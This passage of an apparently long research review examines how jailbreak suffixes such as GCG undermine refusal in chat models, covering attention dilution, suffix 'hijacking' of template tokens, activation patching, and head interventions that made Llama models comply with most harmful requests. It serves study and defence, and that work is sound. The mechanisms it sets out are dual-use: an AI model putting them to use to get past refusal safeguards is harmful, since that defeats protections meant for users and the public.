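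A median pooled over all heads may also fail to show what happens in the heads that matter for refusal. Suppose a model has 700 heads, and 20 of them carry the information that leads to refusal. The median could fall to 0.3 while those 20 attended to the request as much as before, or stay at 0.9 while all 20 stopped attending to it. Because the rate is a ratio, a head whose attention to the request falls from 0.001 to 0.0003 also counts as much as one where it falls from 0.5 to 0.15. Researchers would need to identify the heads that matter for refusal beforehand, on prompts without jailbreaks, and then report the rate for those heads alone.

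### Attention to sensitive words

In *Feint and Attack*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the average attention that Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B gave to the verbs and nouns in a prompt, which they treat as its sensitive words. They compared this with the success rates of five jailbreak methods that hide a request in longer text, as judged by a pattern-matching grader. The least successful method had an average attention of 0.0094 and succeeded on 29% of requests, while the most successful had an average of 0.0053 and succeeded on 80%.

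The pattern is much less regular in between. On Llama-2-7B, two of the methods had almost the same attention score, 0.0089 and 0.0087, but their success rates were 30% and 69% under the pattern grader. With GPT-4o as the grader, the rates were 23% and 28%. The correlation is weak evidence because it covers only five methods and the success rates depend so much on the grader.

Prompt length could also explain the link between lower attention to sensitive words and jailbreak success. Attention weights sum to 1, so the average token receives at most 0.01 in a 100-token prompt and at most 0.005 in a 200-token prompt. If sensitive words received exactly average attention and all the attention stayed on the prompt, the scores of 0.0094 and 0.0053 would correspond to prompts of about 106 and 189 tokens. An elaborate disguise could make a prompt both longer and more effective, for unrelated reasons.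 Pu and colleagues report no control for prompt length. They could have compared successful and failed prompts of equal length, or divided each score by the average attention per token. Hu and colleagues' GCG experiment doesn't have this weakness, because the suffix never grows.

### Do attention weights explain what a model does?

Researchers disputed whether attention explains a model's output well before anyone applied the idea to jailbreaks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that people should not treat attention weights as showing which words are responsible for a model's output. Most of their experiments used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews, classifying medical notes and answering questions.

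First they compared each word's attention weight with how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. For film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.34, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For classifying newsgroup posts as baseball or hockey, it was between 0.06 and 0.20. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word, also agreed poorly with attention.

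Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. They could often find very different weights that produced nearly the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". The alternative weights highlighted "was", and the network still predicted a negative review with the same confidence.

In one of their comparisons, attention agreed much better with the other measures when the network processed each word separately before the attention layer. In a recurrent network, the vector at one word also contains information about its neighbours, so attention to that position can draw on those words too. Transformers also mix information between positions, so the suffix's vectors can contain information about the request. A template token that attends to the suffix may therefore still receive, indirectly,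 the information that the request is harmful. The attention rate measures only direct attention to the request, so it could overstate how much of the request the model has lost.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence about weak correlations but objected to the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, disconnected from the part of the network that normally computes them, so the trained network might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought the standard was too strict. In their view, attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and another explanation doesn't make it false.

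They proposed several tests, and three of them have useful counterparts here:

- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones and retrained the network. On one news task the score barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960, so the weights there could not explain much. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. For jailbreaks, the corresponding question is whether compliance depends on the weights at all, or whether the model would comply with the same suffix under quite different ones.
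- They retrained the network with different random seeds to see how much attention varies for no interesting reason. A jailbreak study could run the search several times for each request. If working suffixes had attention rates anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, and failed ones covered the same range, a median of 0.3 would mean little.
- They trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention. This was possible, but the resulting weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They were also less useful. When Wiegreffe and Pinter used them to guide a simpler model on film reviews, it scored 0.700, compared with 0.905 for the original weights and 0.863 for equal weights.

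The third test shows that learned attention can contain real information about which words matter, even where other weights would give the same answer. Jain and Wallace also found an exception to their main result. When a network predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing its attention changed the prediction, probably because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis. Harmful requests may often be similar, with most of the evidence in two or three words. If so, losing attention to those words could matter a great deal.

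Neither side of this dispute studied a model like a chat model, which has many layers of attention heads and MLPs, but the dispute is still a good reason to treat the attention rate as a clue to be tested. Comparing real suffixes with one another would avoid Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection, because the model itself computes the weights for every suffix. Hu and colleagues also did more than observe the weights, since they built a defence, Attention Sharpening, that changes them directly.

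### Counting what a head copies

A separate problem is that the weights leave out half of what an attention head does. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the size of each token's value contribution instead. In the notation of the first section, this is

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j \rVert$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

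Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT, an earlier transformer that reads a whole passage at once. Separator marks, commas and full stops received very large weights but generally contributed little. For separators, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. The researchers suggest that attending to a separator is a way for a head to do nothing. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75, although their weights were no larger on average.

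Applied to a jailbreak, the correction could change the attention rate considerably. Imagine a request of two tokens, one a common word with a short vector and the other the word that makes the request harmful:

| Request token | Vector length | Weight without suffix | Weight with suffix | Contribution without suffix | Contribution with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
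| Harmful word | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Total | | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The attention rate is 0.30/0.75, or 0.4. Calculated from contributions instead, the ratio is 0.42/0.60, or 0.7. It is higher because most of the lost attention had been going to a word that contributed very little. It could also be lower than the attention rate, if the harmful word lost the most attention. The two would be equal if every request token lost attention in the same proportion, since a suffix can't change the request's value vectors.

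The suffix's contribution is harder to guess because unreadable suffixes often mix punctuation with rare word fragments. If chat models behaved like BERT, the punctuation would contribute less than its attention weight suggests, and the fragments would contribute more.

Vector length still doesn't show direction, so of two contributions of equal size, one can push a model towards refusal and the other away from it. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* found that, in Llama-3-70B, the jailbreak's tokens had a median contribution of about −4 in the heads that jailbreaks suppress and about +2 in the heads that stay active. Attention weights and vector lengths are never negative, so neither could have revealed this difference in sign.

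### Evidence from newer models

Hu and colleagues studied four chat models from 2023 and 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat of their measurement on newer chat models. The closest recent work is on guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts and replies for harmful content. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) studied why these miss unsafe passages in long texts, and included several of the controls that the jailbreak studies lack.

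Researchers hid an unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. Average detection of unsafe content across 13 guard models fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. To test the effect of length alone, they also filled the same space with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection then fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%, so most of the loss in the first test came from the shrinking share of unsafe text.

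Chen and colleagues measured attention in six guard models from the position where the model makes its decision. Attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the harmless text grew, and rose when that passage was repeated. After they controlled for length, attention and detection still had a correlation of 0.56. A similar control would help with the reverse jailbreak experiment, where both curves depend on the share of masked text.

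In intervention experiments, showing the guards only the unsafe passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%, while showing them an equal amount of harmless text lowered it to 24.0%. Multiplying attention to the unsafe passage by 2, 4 and 8 in a small set of heads that reliably focus on it raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points. Doing the same in randomly chosen heads slightly reduced detection. This is direct evidence that attention to unsafe text affects detection, and that some heads matter far more than others. But even the eightfold boost produced only a modest gain, so either other heads also matter or much of the failure comes from something that extra attention doesn't repair.

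These results make dilution a credible mechanism in general, but they involve far more dilution than a GCG suffix produces by length alone. Detection in prompts was 73.7% when the unsafe passage made up at least half of the words and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. A 15-token request followed by a 60-token suffix still makes up a fifth of the user's text. The suffix would have to receive far more attention per token than ordinary prose does to have a comparable effect. GCG suffixes may well do this, given how far the attention rate fell during the search, but they can also change the residual stream in ways that Wikipedia articles do not.

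## Experiments that cut or restore the paths between tokens

Measurements of attention can show that a suffix draws attention away from a request, but not whether the jailbreak depends on that shift. To test this, researchers have to change what passes between tokens and see whether the reply changes. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the paths out of the suffix in successful jailbreaks, and copied internal activity from successful jailbreaks into failed ones.

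Most of their work used Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google. They ran GCG 300 times, each time against one harmful request, and also kept suffixes from intermediate steps, for a total of 1,200 suffixes of 20 tokens each. They combined every suffix with each of 741 harmful requests from two public collections, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. They also made 100 suffixes each for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B and used them to check some later results, but they ran the blocking and copying experiments only on Gemma2-2B.

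### Blocking the paths out of the suffix

Attention knockout blocks attention from chosen positions to chosen earlier ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention to the suffix from one group of later tokens at a time, such as the chat template tokens or the first words of the reply. They applied each block in every layer and counted how many jailbreaks then failed.

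Blocking attention from the template to the suffix made nearly all the jailbreaks fail, and the model refused. Blocking attention from other groups of tokens only occasionally had this effect.

The transformer's design guarantees much of this result. With the path blocked, a model that refuses the plain request will also begin this reply with a refusal, and will usually finish it. So the template path would look essential even if the suffix also strongly affected the rest of the reply.

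To address this problem, the researchers reran the experiment with the start of the reply already written. They tried neutral openings, such as spaces or punctuation, and a single agreeable word. The model now computed its first new word at a reply token, which could still attend to the suffix directly, but nearly all the jailbreaks failed.

In a harder test, they started each reply with a whole agreeable phrase. The template path was still the most important, and for most suffixes, blocking it made more than 60% of the jailbreaks fail. This is the most informative knockout result because the experiment's design doesn't guarantee it. Evidently, producing an agreeable opening is not the only effect a suffix has through the template.

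How much of the suffix's contribution a block removes depends on how often the same opening phrase fails without a suffix. Suppose the block makes 60% of the jailbreaks fail. If the phrase alone also fails on 60% of the requests, the block has removed everything the suffix contributed. If the phrase alone fails on 90%, a third of the suffix's contribution remains and must reach the reply by another route. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes made agreeable openings more effective than a meaningless suffix did, so the GCG suffixes contributed something.

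### Copying a successful run into a failed one

Activation patching copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the first run's behaviour carries over. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a typical case. A researcher records a model's activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one component's activation with the recorded one. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably matters for recalling the city.

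Ben-Tov and colleagues used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. They ran the failed prompt without changing its text, but replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens, in every layer, with those from the successful run. This produced a jailbreak in most pairs. Also copying the outputs at the first few reply tokens helped slightly, and extending the copying further added little.

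They conclude that the flow of information from suffix to template is "invariably necessary and mostly sufficient" for the jailbreak. But copying an attention output transfers much more than that flow. It transfers attention weights and values together, and it includes what the template took from the request. If the successful suffix reduced the request's share of attention, the copying transfers that reduction to the failed run too.

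Copying the attention outputs also determines the MLP outputs at the template tokens, which the researchers did not copy directly. The template tokens are the same in both prompts, so each starts with the same vector. Once the first attention output matches the successful run, the first MLP receives the same input and produces the same output. The same happens at each later layer, so after the last layer the residual stream at every template token is identical to that of the successful run.

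The model must therefore begin its reply with the same word as in the successful jailbreak, since the researchers always had it choose the most likely token. It could still have refused after that, because from the second word onwards the reply tokens attend to a prompt that still contains the failed suffix. In most pairs, the model gave a harmful answer anyway. The state of a few template tokens is therefore usually enough to sustain a jailbreak, even when the suffix in the prompt doesn't work by itself.

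Some of these successes may come from the reply's opening words alone, because models often complete a harmful answer once it has begun. To test this, researchers could start the failed run with the first few words of the successful reply, without copying any internal state. If that restored nearly as many jailbreaks, the template's internal state would matter mainly because it affects how the reply begins.

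### Pitfalls of breaking and restoring

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that experiments that break a behaviour show which activations are necessary for it, while experiments that restore it show which are sufficient, and that neither result implies the other.

A jailbreak may have several causes that work together, so undoing one cause and adding one can give different results. Suppose a jailbreak needs both dilution of the request and injection from the suffix. Undoing either one will bring back the refusal, but adding only one to a failed attack won't make it succeed. If either is enough by itself, adding one will make a failed attack succeed, but undoing one in an attack that uses both will change nothing, because the other still works. A researcher who ran only one kind of experiment could wrongly conclude that dilution is irrelevant.

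| How the two causes combine | Undo dilution in a successful attack | Add dilution to a failed attack with neither cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Refusal returns | Still refuses |
| Either is enough | Jailbreak still works | Jailbreak works |

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment on the template path, which is a strength of the study. They didn't run both on dilution and injection separately.

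An intervention can also mislead by putting the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of removing information from a prompt: swapping a key word for a similar one, and adding random noise to the key word's vector. In GPT-2 XL, the layers that seemed to store facts had a measured peak importance two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps.

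They traced part of the difference to disrupted attention in a smaller model, GPT-2 small. On a task where the model had to pick the correct one of two names, certain heads normally gave the correct name an attention weight of 0.58. With noise, they gave it 0.26 and the other name 0.21. The noise removed information the heads needed and also interfered with how they worked.

The jailbreak experiments seem fairly safe from this problem. Blocking the path between the suffix and the template gives the template tokens nearly the same input as they would get with a plain request. The model then refused, whereas a badly disrupted model might have produced nonsense. In the copying experiment, the copied activations came from a real run on the same request. The combination is still artificial, because the reply tokens attend to a template state from one prompt and a suffix from another.

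Patching several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each one alone. In Zhang and Nanda's tests on groups of neighbouring MLP layers, the peak effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times that sum. Ben-Tov and colleagues patched the attention outputs in every layer at once, so their result shows which positions matter, but not which layers matter or whether any one layer would have a large effect.

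The choice of measure can also hide effects. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring the probability of the right answer can miss components that lower it. If the probability is already near zero before patching, such a component can barely lower it further. Similarly, the knockout experiment starts from successful jailbreaks and counts only how many fail, so it cannot detect a path from the suffix that weakens the jailbreak.

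### How much of the template's input comes from the suffix

Having found that the template path matters, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of what the last template token receives comes from the suffix. Their dominance score builds on the value contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring. For a group of tokens $T$ in one layer, it is

$$D_T = \frac{\Big(\sum_{j \in T}\sum_h a^{(h)}_{nj}\, W^{(h)}_O W^{(h)}_V\, x_j\Big)\cdot Y}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

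The part in brackets sums the group's value contributions to the last template token, $n$, over all heads $h$. $Y$ is the layer's total attention output at that position. The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so the score is high when the group's contribution is large and points the same way as the total. The scores of all the groups add up to 1, although a group's score can be negative if its contribution points the opposite way.

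To see what the score captures and misses, suppose the vectors have only two entries, and the second is the amount along the refusal direction. The request always writes (1, 1), and the rest of the prompt always writes (1, 0).

| Prompt | Suffix writes | Total output $Y$ | Dominance of the request | Dominance of the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | nothing | (2, 1) | 0.60 | none |
| Suffix A | (4, −1) | (6, 0) | 0.17 | 0.67 |
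| Suffix B | (4, 1) | (6, 2) | 0.20 | 0.65 |

For suffix A, the score is (4 × 6 + (−1) × 0) / 36, or 0.67. Suffix B has almost the same dominance, but it doubles the refusal signal, while A cancels it completely. The score measures how much of the output a suffix accounts for, but is a poor guide to whether that output favours refusal.

The request's dominance also falls from 0.60 to 0.17 with suffix A, although the vector contributed by the request is exactly the same as before. This score can therefore fall sharply without the request losing any attention. The lower share may still matter, because transformers rescale vectors between steps, and a very large contribution from the suffix can shrink the request's part of the result. But that would be a different process from dilution through attention weights.

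Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of text, all roughly 20 tokens long:

- random characters or words
- irrelevant statements, such as a fact about an animal
- instructions about the style of the reply
- forceful instructions to begin with something harmless, such as a greeting
- forceful instructions to begin by agreeing, which people also use as handwritten jailbreaks

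They added each kind to the same 30 harmful requests and averaged the dominance over the upper half of the layers. The average for GCG suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of any other kind. The researchers call this hijacking. The pattern was similar when they averaged over all the layers. GCG suffixes were unusual even compared with text that had high dominance when added to harmless requests.

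Since the texts were about equally long, length can't explain the difference. The request contributed much less with a GCG suffix than with the others, and the tokens that open the user's turn seem to have lost influence too. Competition from the suffix would produce this pattern, whether through attention weights or through the size of what the suffix adds.

High dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for jailbreaks in general. Handwritten instructions to agree had much lower dominance but can also work as jailbreaks. Dominance scores varied widely among failed GCG attacks.

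### Suffixes that work on many requests

Some suffixes work on many requests besides the one used to find them. Ben-Tov and colleagues define a suffix's universality as its success rate over all 741 requests. Most of their suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

If these suffixes work partly through dominance, the more universal ones should be more dominant. The researchers averaged the dominance of each of 350 suffixes over a set of harmful requests, then compared the suffixes' ranking by dominance with their ranking by universality. The two rankings were unrelated in the first and last layers but clearly related in layers 18 to 21. In layer 20 the rank correlation was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. When they repeated the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 100 suffixes, the correlation was 0.62 in layer 21, with an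 interval of 0.46 to 0.74.

They identified the best layers using 10 requests and found similar correlations on 20 others, so the result isn't just an accident of picking the best of many layers. The trend also held among prompts the model refused. Universal suffixes have more dominance even when they fail, so dominance isn't just a by-product of the model being about to comply.

The same check shows that a suffix can have high dominance and still fail on a particular request. In those cases, the outcome must depend on something about the request or about the information the suffix passes to later tokens.

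A correlation of 0.55 means that a suffix's rank on dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in its rank on universality (about 22% to 38% across the confidence interval). Dominance is a useful predictor, particularly since it requires no generated text, but most of the variation has some other source.

How the researchers collected the suffixes also weakens the correlation as evidence of a cause. The 1,200 suffixes came from only 300 searches, so many are earlier and later versions of one another. Dominance rises during a search, and later suffixes should tend to be more universal because the search has had longer to improve them. Mixing suffixes from different steps could therefore produce a correlation even if dominance had no effect on universality. Including related versions also makes the confidence interval too narrow. Comparing only the final suffixes from separate searches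 would avoid both problems.

The correlation also doesn't show whether the attention weights or the values matter more. Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar relationship using only the highest attention weights from the template to the suffix, without the values. The relationship also held when they measured dominance along a single direction, the average difference between what successful and failed attacks added to the last template token's representation. This result is the most interesting for the injection claim because it suggests that universal suffixes add something in common. But the researchers calculated the direction from successful GCG attacks, so it would contain whatever those attacks share, including features unrelated to refusal.

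### Refusal and the template tokens

If refusal depends heavily on the template tokens, this should also show up without a jailbreak attempt. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one with the same number of tokens, and measured how the last template token divided its attention between the request and the template.

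When requests were harmful, some heads shifted attention from the request towards the template. One head in Llama-3-8B attended mainly to the concrete noun "tea" in a harmless prompt, but to the template token "assistant" in a harmful one.

This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the dilution claim, because models normally refuse these harmful requests even though some heads attend to them less than to harmless requests. The earlier template tokens have probably already collected information from the request, so the last template token can get it from them. Hu and colleagues' attention rate doesn't measure this indirect route.

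Leong and colleagues then tested the route with activation patching. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced the value vectors of some tokens with those from a harmless request. They did this either at the request's tokens or at all the template tokens except the last. They then measured how far the vector at the last token moved towards its usual position for harmless requests. This measure separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy on average.

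Replacing the template's values in a few important heads had a large effect. Replacing the request's values had a much smaller effect, and in most models the difference stayed large as the researchers patched more heads. The template's words are the same in every prompt, so any information about harm in the template's values must have come from the request. That information apparently reaches the last template token mainly in two steps, first from the request to the earlier template tokens and then from those tokens to the last one.

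Because that experiment covers only an internal measure, Leong and colleagues also examined the models' replies. They replaced the template's values in some attention heads with those from a harmless request throughout the reply. The models then complied with many more harmful requests, at rates similar to or higher than those of three existing jailbreak methods. The effect was especially clear in the Llama 3 models, which had resisted some of those methods well.

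In this test the request was unchanged and no added tokens competed for attention, so changing what the template tokens pass on can remove refusal without such competition. But a researcher with access to the model's internals can make changes that no suffix could, so the result doesn't show that GCG works the same way.

To look for signs of the same process in real jailbreaks of Llama-3-8B, the researchers tracked a harmfulness signal at the template tokens, layer by layer. In failed attacks, the signal at the last few tokens started low but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of an ordinary harmful request, while in successful attacks it rose only modestly. So jailbreak text can weaken the signal in the early layers and still fail if the later layers recover it.

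*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a comparable pattern in newer and larger models, including Qwen3 and Llama-3.1-70B. In successful jailbreaks, the signal remained substantial at the request but was much weaker at the start of the assistant's turn. The signal's persistence at the request is informative when the roleplay text comes before the request, because that text could have weakened it, whereas causal masking prevents a suffix from doing so.

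### What remains of the three claims

The dilution claim is plausible only in a narrower form. A jailbreak doesn't seem to require the reply tokens to attend less to the request than in a failed attack, because copying the template's state was usually enough for a jailbreak. Low direct attention from the last template token can't explain compliance by itself, since it also occurs when models refuse. If dilution matters, it probably affects the template tokens as they collect information from the request.

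Neither of the main experiments can distinguish dilution from injection at those tokens. Doing so would require the cut described earlier, which deletes the suffix's value contributions but keeps the attention weights. Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence, Hijacking Suppression, comes close because it shrinks the strongest contributions without returning attention to the request.

Injection has somewhat better support. GCG suffixes contribute an unusually large part of what the template receives, and Leong and colleagues showed that changing the content of the template's values can be enough to make a model comply. Together, these findings don't show that what GCG suffixes contribute works against refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly measured the size of the contribution, and they leave open which directions it strengthens.

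The carrier claim remains untested, and the researchers also leave the role of the MLPs open. Their copying experiment couldn't test that role because the MLPs at the template tokens automatically produced the same outputs as in the successful run. Holding those outputs at their values from the failed run would test it, but if copying then failed to restore the jailbreak, the cause might only be that the artificial combination had disrupted the model.

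Such a test would need a good control. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* looked for a path through one MLP, and restoring that MLP's output reduced the measured effect from 40.6 to 28.1 percentage points. Restoring the next layer's MLP, the control, reduced it by the same amount. Without the control, the first result would have looked like good evidence for the path.

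## Experiments on individual attention heads

Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked and copied attention in all of a layer's heads at once. A chat model with 7 billion parameters typically has about a thousand heads. If only a few of them carry the information that leads to refusal, a jailbreak needs to disturb only those.

Researchers have tested this by altering chosen heads and checking whether the model still refuses, but their results differ widely. In one study, changing eight heads made Llama-3-8B comply with 95% of the harmful requests. In another, removing 20 heads from the same model eliminated one refusal out of 49.

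### Flattening a head and removing it

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, two chat models built from the same base model. They altered heads in two ways. To flatten a head, they multiplied its query or key matrix by a number close to zero. All the head's scores then become nearly equal, so position $i$ gives the same weight to every position it can see:

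$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{i}$$

A head with flattened attention weights still writes to the residual stream, but it writes an average over the whole prompt. Another experiment nearly eliminated a head's output by multiplying its value matrix by a number close to zero, which left its attention weights unchanged.

Generating replies with each head altered in turn would have taken an estimated 850 hours on one graphics processor. Zhou and colleagues therefore scored each head $h$ by how much altering it changed the model's next-token probabilities for a request $x$:

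$$S(x, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_h(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_h$ is the probability distribution with the head altered, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. Any large change gives a high score, including one that breaks the model. The researchers argue that refusals are so uniform that a large change is probably a move towards compliance, and they checked this by generating replies with the top-scoring heads altered.

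Flattening the top-scoring head for each request raised Llama-2's average compliance from 4% to 64%, and Vicuna's from 27% to 55%. The top-scoring head could differ from request to request, so this doesn't show that one head handles them all. The researchers therefore also chose heads by their effect on the model's top-layer activations over a whole set of harmful requests. Flattening a single head chosen this way raised Llama-2's compliance by 63 percentage points on one set and 58 on another. One head in layer 2 stood out, and flattening most of the other 1,023 made very little difference.

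Removing heads had much less effect. These are the increases in Llama-2's compliance, in percentage points, averaged over experiments that altered between one and five heads:

| How they chose the heads | Set of requests | Flattening | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the whole set | MaliciousInstruct | 68 | 2 |
| For the whole set | JailbreakBench | 63 | 0 |
| For each request | MaliciousInstruct | 46 | 22 |
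| For each request | JailbreakBench | 50 | 30 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads matter because they extract the information that a request is harmful, which a head with uniform attention can't do. But a head whose output is removed can't pass on that information either, so this doesn't explain why removing the output has so little effect.

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on one harmful word in a 20-token prompt. That word's value is +2 along the refusal direction and the other tokens' values are 0, so the head adds 1.6 towards refusal. Removing the head reduces this to 0, and flattening its attention so that every token gets an equal share reduces it to 2/20, or 0.1. Both remove nearly the same refusal signal. But flattening also raises the other 19 tokens' combined share of attention from 0.2 to 0.95, so their contribution in other directions could become nearly five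 times as strong.

If flattening such a head ends refusals but removing it doesn't, the flattened head's output must matter as well as the loss of the refusal signal. This is closer to the injection and carrier claims than to dilution. The argument only works if both interventions apply to the same head, but the two methods ranked mostly different heads as important. The contrast was also less consistent in Vicuna. With heads chosen for a whole set, flattening added 11 points on MaliciousInstruct and removal added 13.

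The study's set-up may exaggerate how fragile refusal is. Zhou and colleagues put requests in a bare query-and-answer format, without the models' chat templates or a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). With its official template and system prompt, Llama-2 refused every request before flattening and complied with a little over 30% afterward. That is still a large effect for one head, but it is about half the effect found with the bare format.

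Their grader searched for phrases typical of refusals, including ordinary words such as "However" and "illegal", so it may have counted some compliant replies as refusals. It also counted very short or repetitive replies as harmless, which excluded some nonsense but not fluent replies that ignored the request.

In another experiment, they gave a safety-trained model the attention parameters of its base version and left everything else unchanged. The model remained almost as safe as before, so safety training must have made most of its important changes elsewhere, perhaps in the MLPs. This suggests that heads inherited from ordinary training carry information about the request and that other components turn it into a refusal. That fits the carrier claim as an account of normal refusals, though a jailbreak could still interfere with how the heads carry that information.

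### Heads that jailbreaks suppress

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li started from successful jailbreaks and looked for heads whose output had changed. They took the refusal direction in a middle layer (12 in Llama-3-8B, 14 in Llama-2-7B) and traced it back to heads in that layer and earlier layers.

For a source vector $x$, the amount of a head's output that lies along a direction $r$ is

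$$r \cdot (W_O W_V x) = (W_V^\top W_O^\top r)\cdot x$$

The vector $W_V^\top W_O^\top r$ therefore describes what the head's input must contain for the head to write along $r$. Yin and colleagues summed these vectors over all the heads in a layer, used the sum as the target direction for the layer below, and repeated this down to layer 0. They scored each head by how strongly its output at the end of the instruction pointed along its own target.

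As published, this procedure follows only routes that pass through a head in every layer on the way up. It omits the direct route, in which an early head's output stays in the residual stream until layer 12. It also ignores the MLPs and normalisation. The scores are therefore less accurate for early heads than for those near the middle layer.

The researchers compared each head's scores on harmless instructions, on harmful requests that the model had refused, and on the same requests inside jailbreaks that worked. For each pair of conditions, they measured the overlap between the two distributions of scores, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are separate. They classed a head as sensitive to harm if its overlap between harmless instructions and harmful requests was below 0.5. They then classed a harm-sensitive head's behaviour as changed by the jailbreak if its overlap between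 plain and jailbroken requests was also below 0.5.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Sensitive to harm, little changed by jailbreaks | 80 | 43 |
| Sensitive to harm, suppressed by jailbreaks | 21 | 20 |
| Sensitive to harm, more active under jailbreaks | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in layers 0 to 3, while the heads that became more active were mostly in layers 5 to 12. Most of the heads that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones either continued to do so under jailbreaks or responded more strongly. This is some of the best evidence that a jailbreak can succeed even when the model still detects the harm. Yin and colleagues also used such persistent signals to build a detector of harmful requests.

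The number of suppressed heads depends heavily on the cut-off. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 gives 7 suppressed heads in Llama-3-8B and 8 in Llama-2-7B, while raising it to 0.6 gives 45 and 40. The data therefore show a range of heads that jailbreaks affect to different degrees, rather than a sharply separate group of about 20.

The choice of prompts is a more serious limitation. Yin and colleagues started with about 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including GCG suffixes, readable searched prompts and many-shot prompts. They kept only those where the model refused the plain request but complied with the jailbreak, which left 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. These rare successes may not be typical of jailbreaks.

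The comparison also contains no failed jailbreaks. The 21 heads might be just as suppressed in the thousands of attempts that Llama-3-8B refused. In that case, their suppression could be a response to unusual text and have little to do with whether a jailbreak succeeds. Measuring those heads in failed attempts on the same requests would test this.

### What the jailbreak text contributes to these heads

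The two groups of heads differed mainly in how they responded to the jailbreak text. In Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, the text's median contribution was about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and +1.5 in the more active ones.

A negative contribution here doesn't necessarily mean that a token writes against refusal, because the researchers measured contributions relative to harmless prompts. For token $k$, the contribution to a head's score at the last position $n$ is

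$$z_k = a_{nk}\,\frac{v_k \cdot r_h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $v_k$ is the token's value vector, $r_h$ is the head's target direction, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's score on harmless instructions. Suppose a head has a $\mu$ of 1 and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, and the jailbreak text receives 0.6 of the head's attention, but its value vectors have no component along the target direction. The text's contribution is then 0.6 × (0 − 1)/0.5, or −1.2.

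A negative score can come from dilution alone if the head normally writes a positive amount. The opposite signs still show that the two groups respond differently to the jailbreak text, but they are weaker evidence for injection than they seem, because the groups' baselines could also differ. Reporting $a_{nk}\,(v_k \cdot r_h)$ without subtracting the mean would show whether the jailbreak text writes against refusal.

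### Pushing eight heads away from refusal

Suppression might be a harmless side effect, so Yin and colleagues imitated it in plain harmful requests that the models almost always refused. At the end of the instruction, they changed the output $o_h$ of each chosen head:

$$o_h \leftarrow o_h - 0.8\, r_h$$

They did this to more and more of the suppressed heads, beginning in layer 0:

| Intervention | Llama-3-8B complied | Llama-2-7B complied |
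|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | about 0% |
| 8 suppressed heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| All suppressed heads (21 and 20) | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| As many random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

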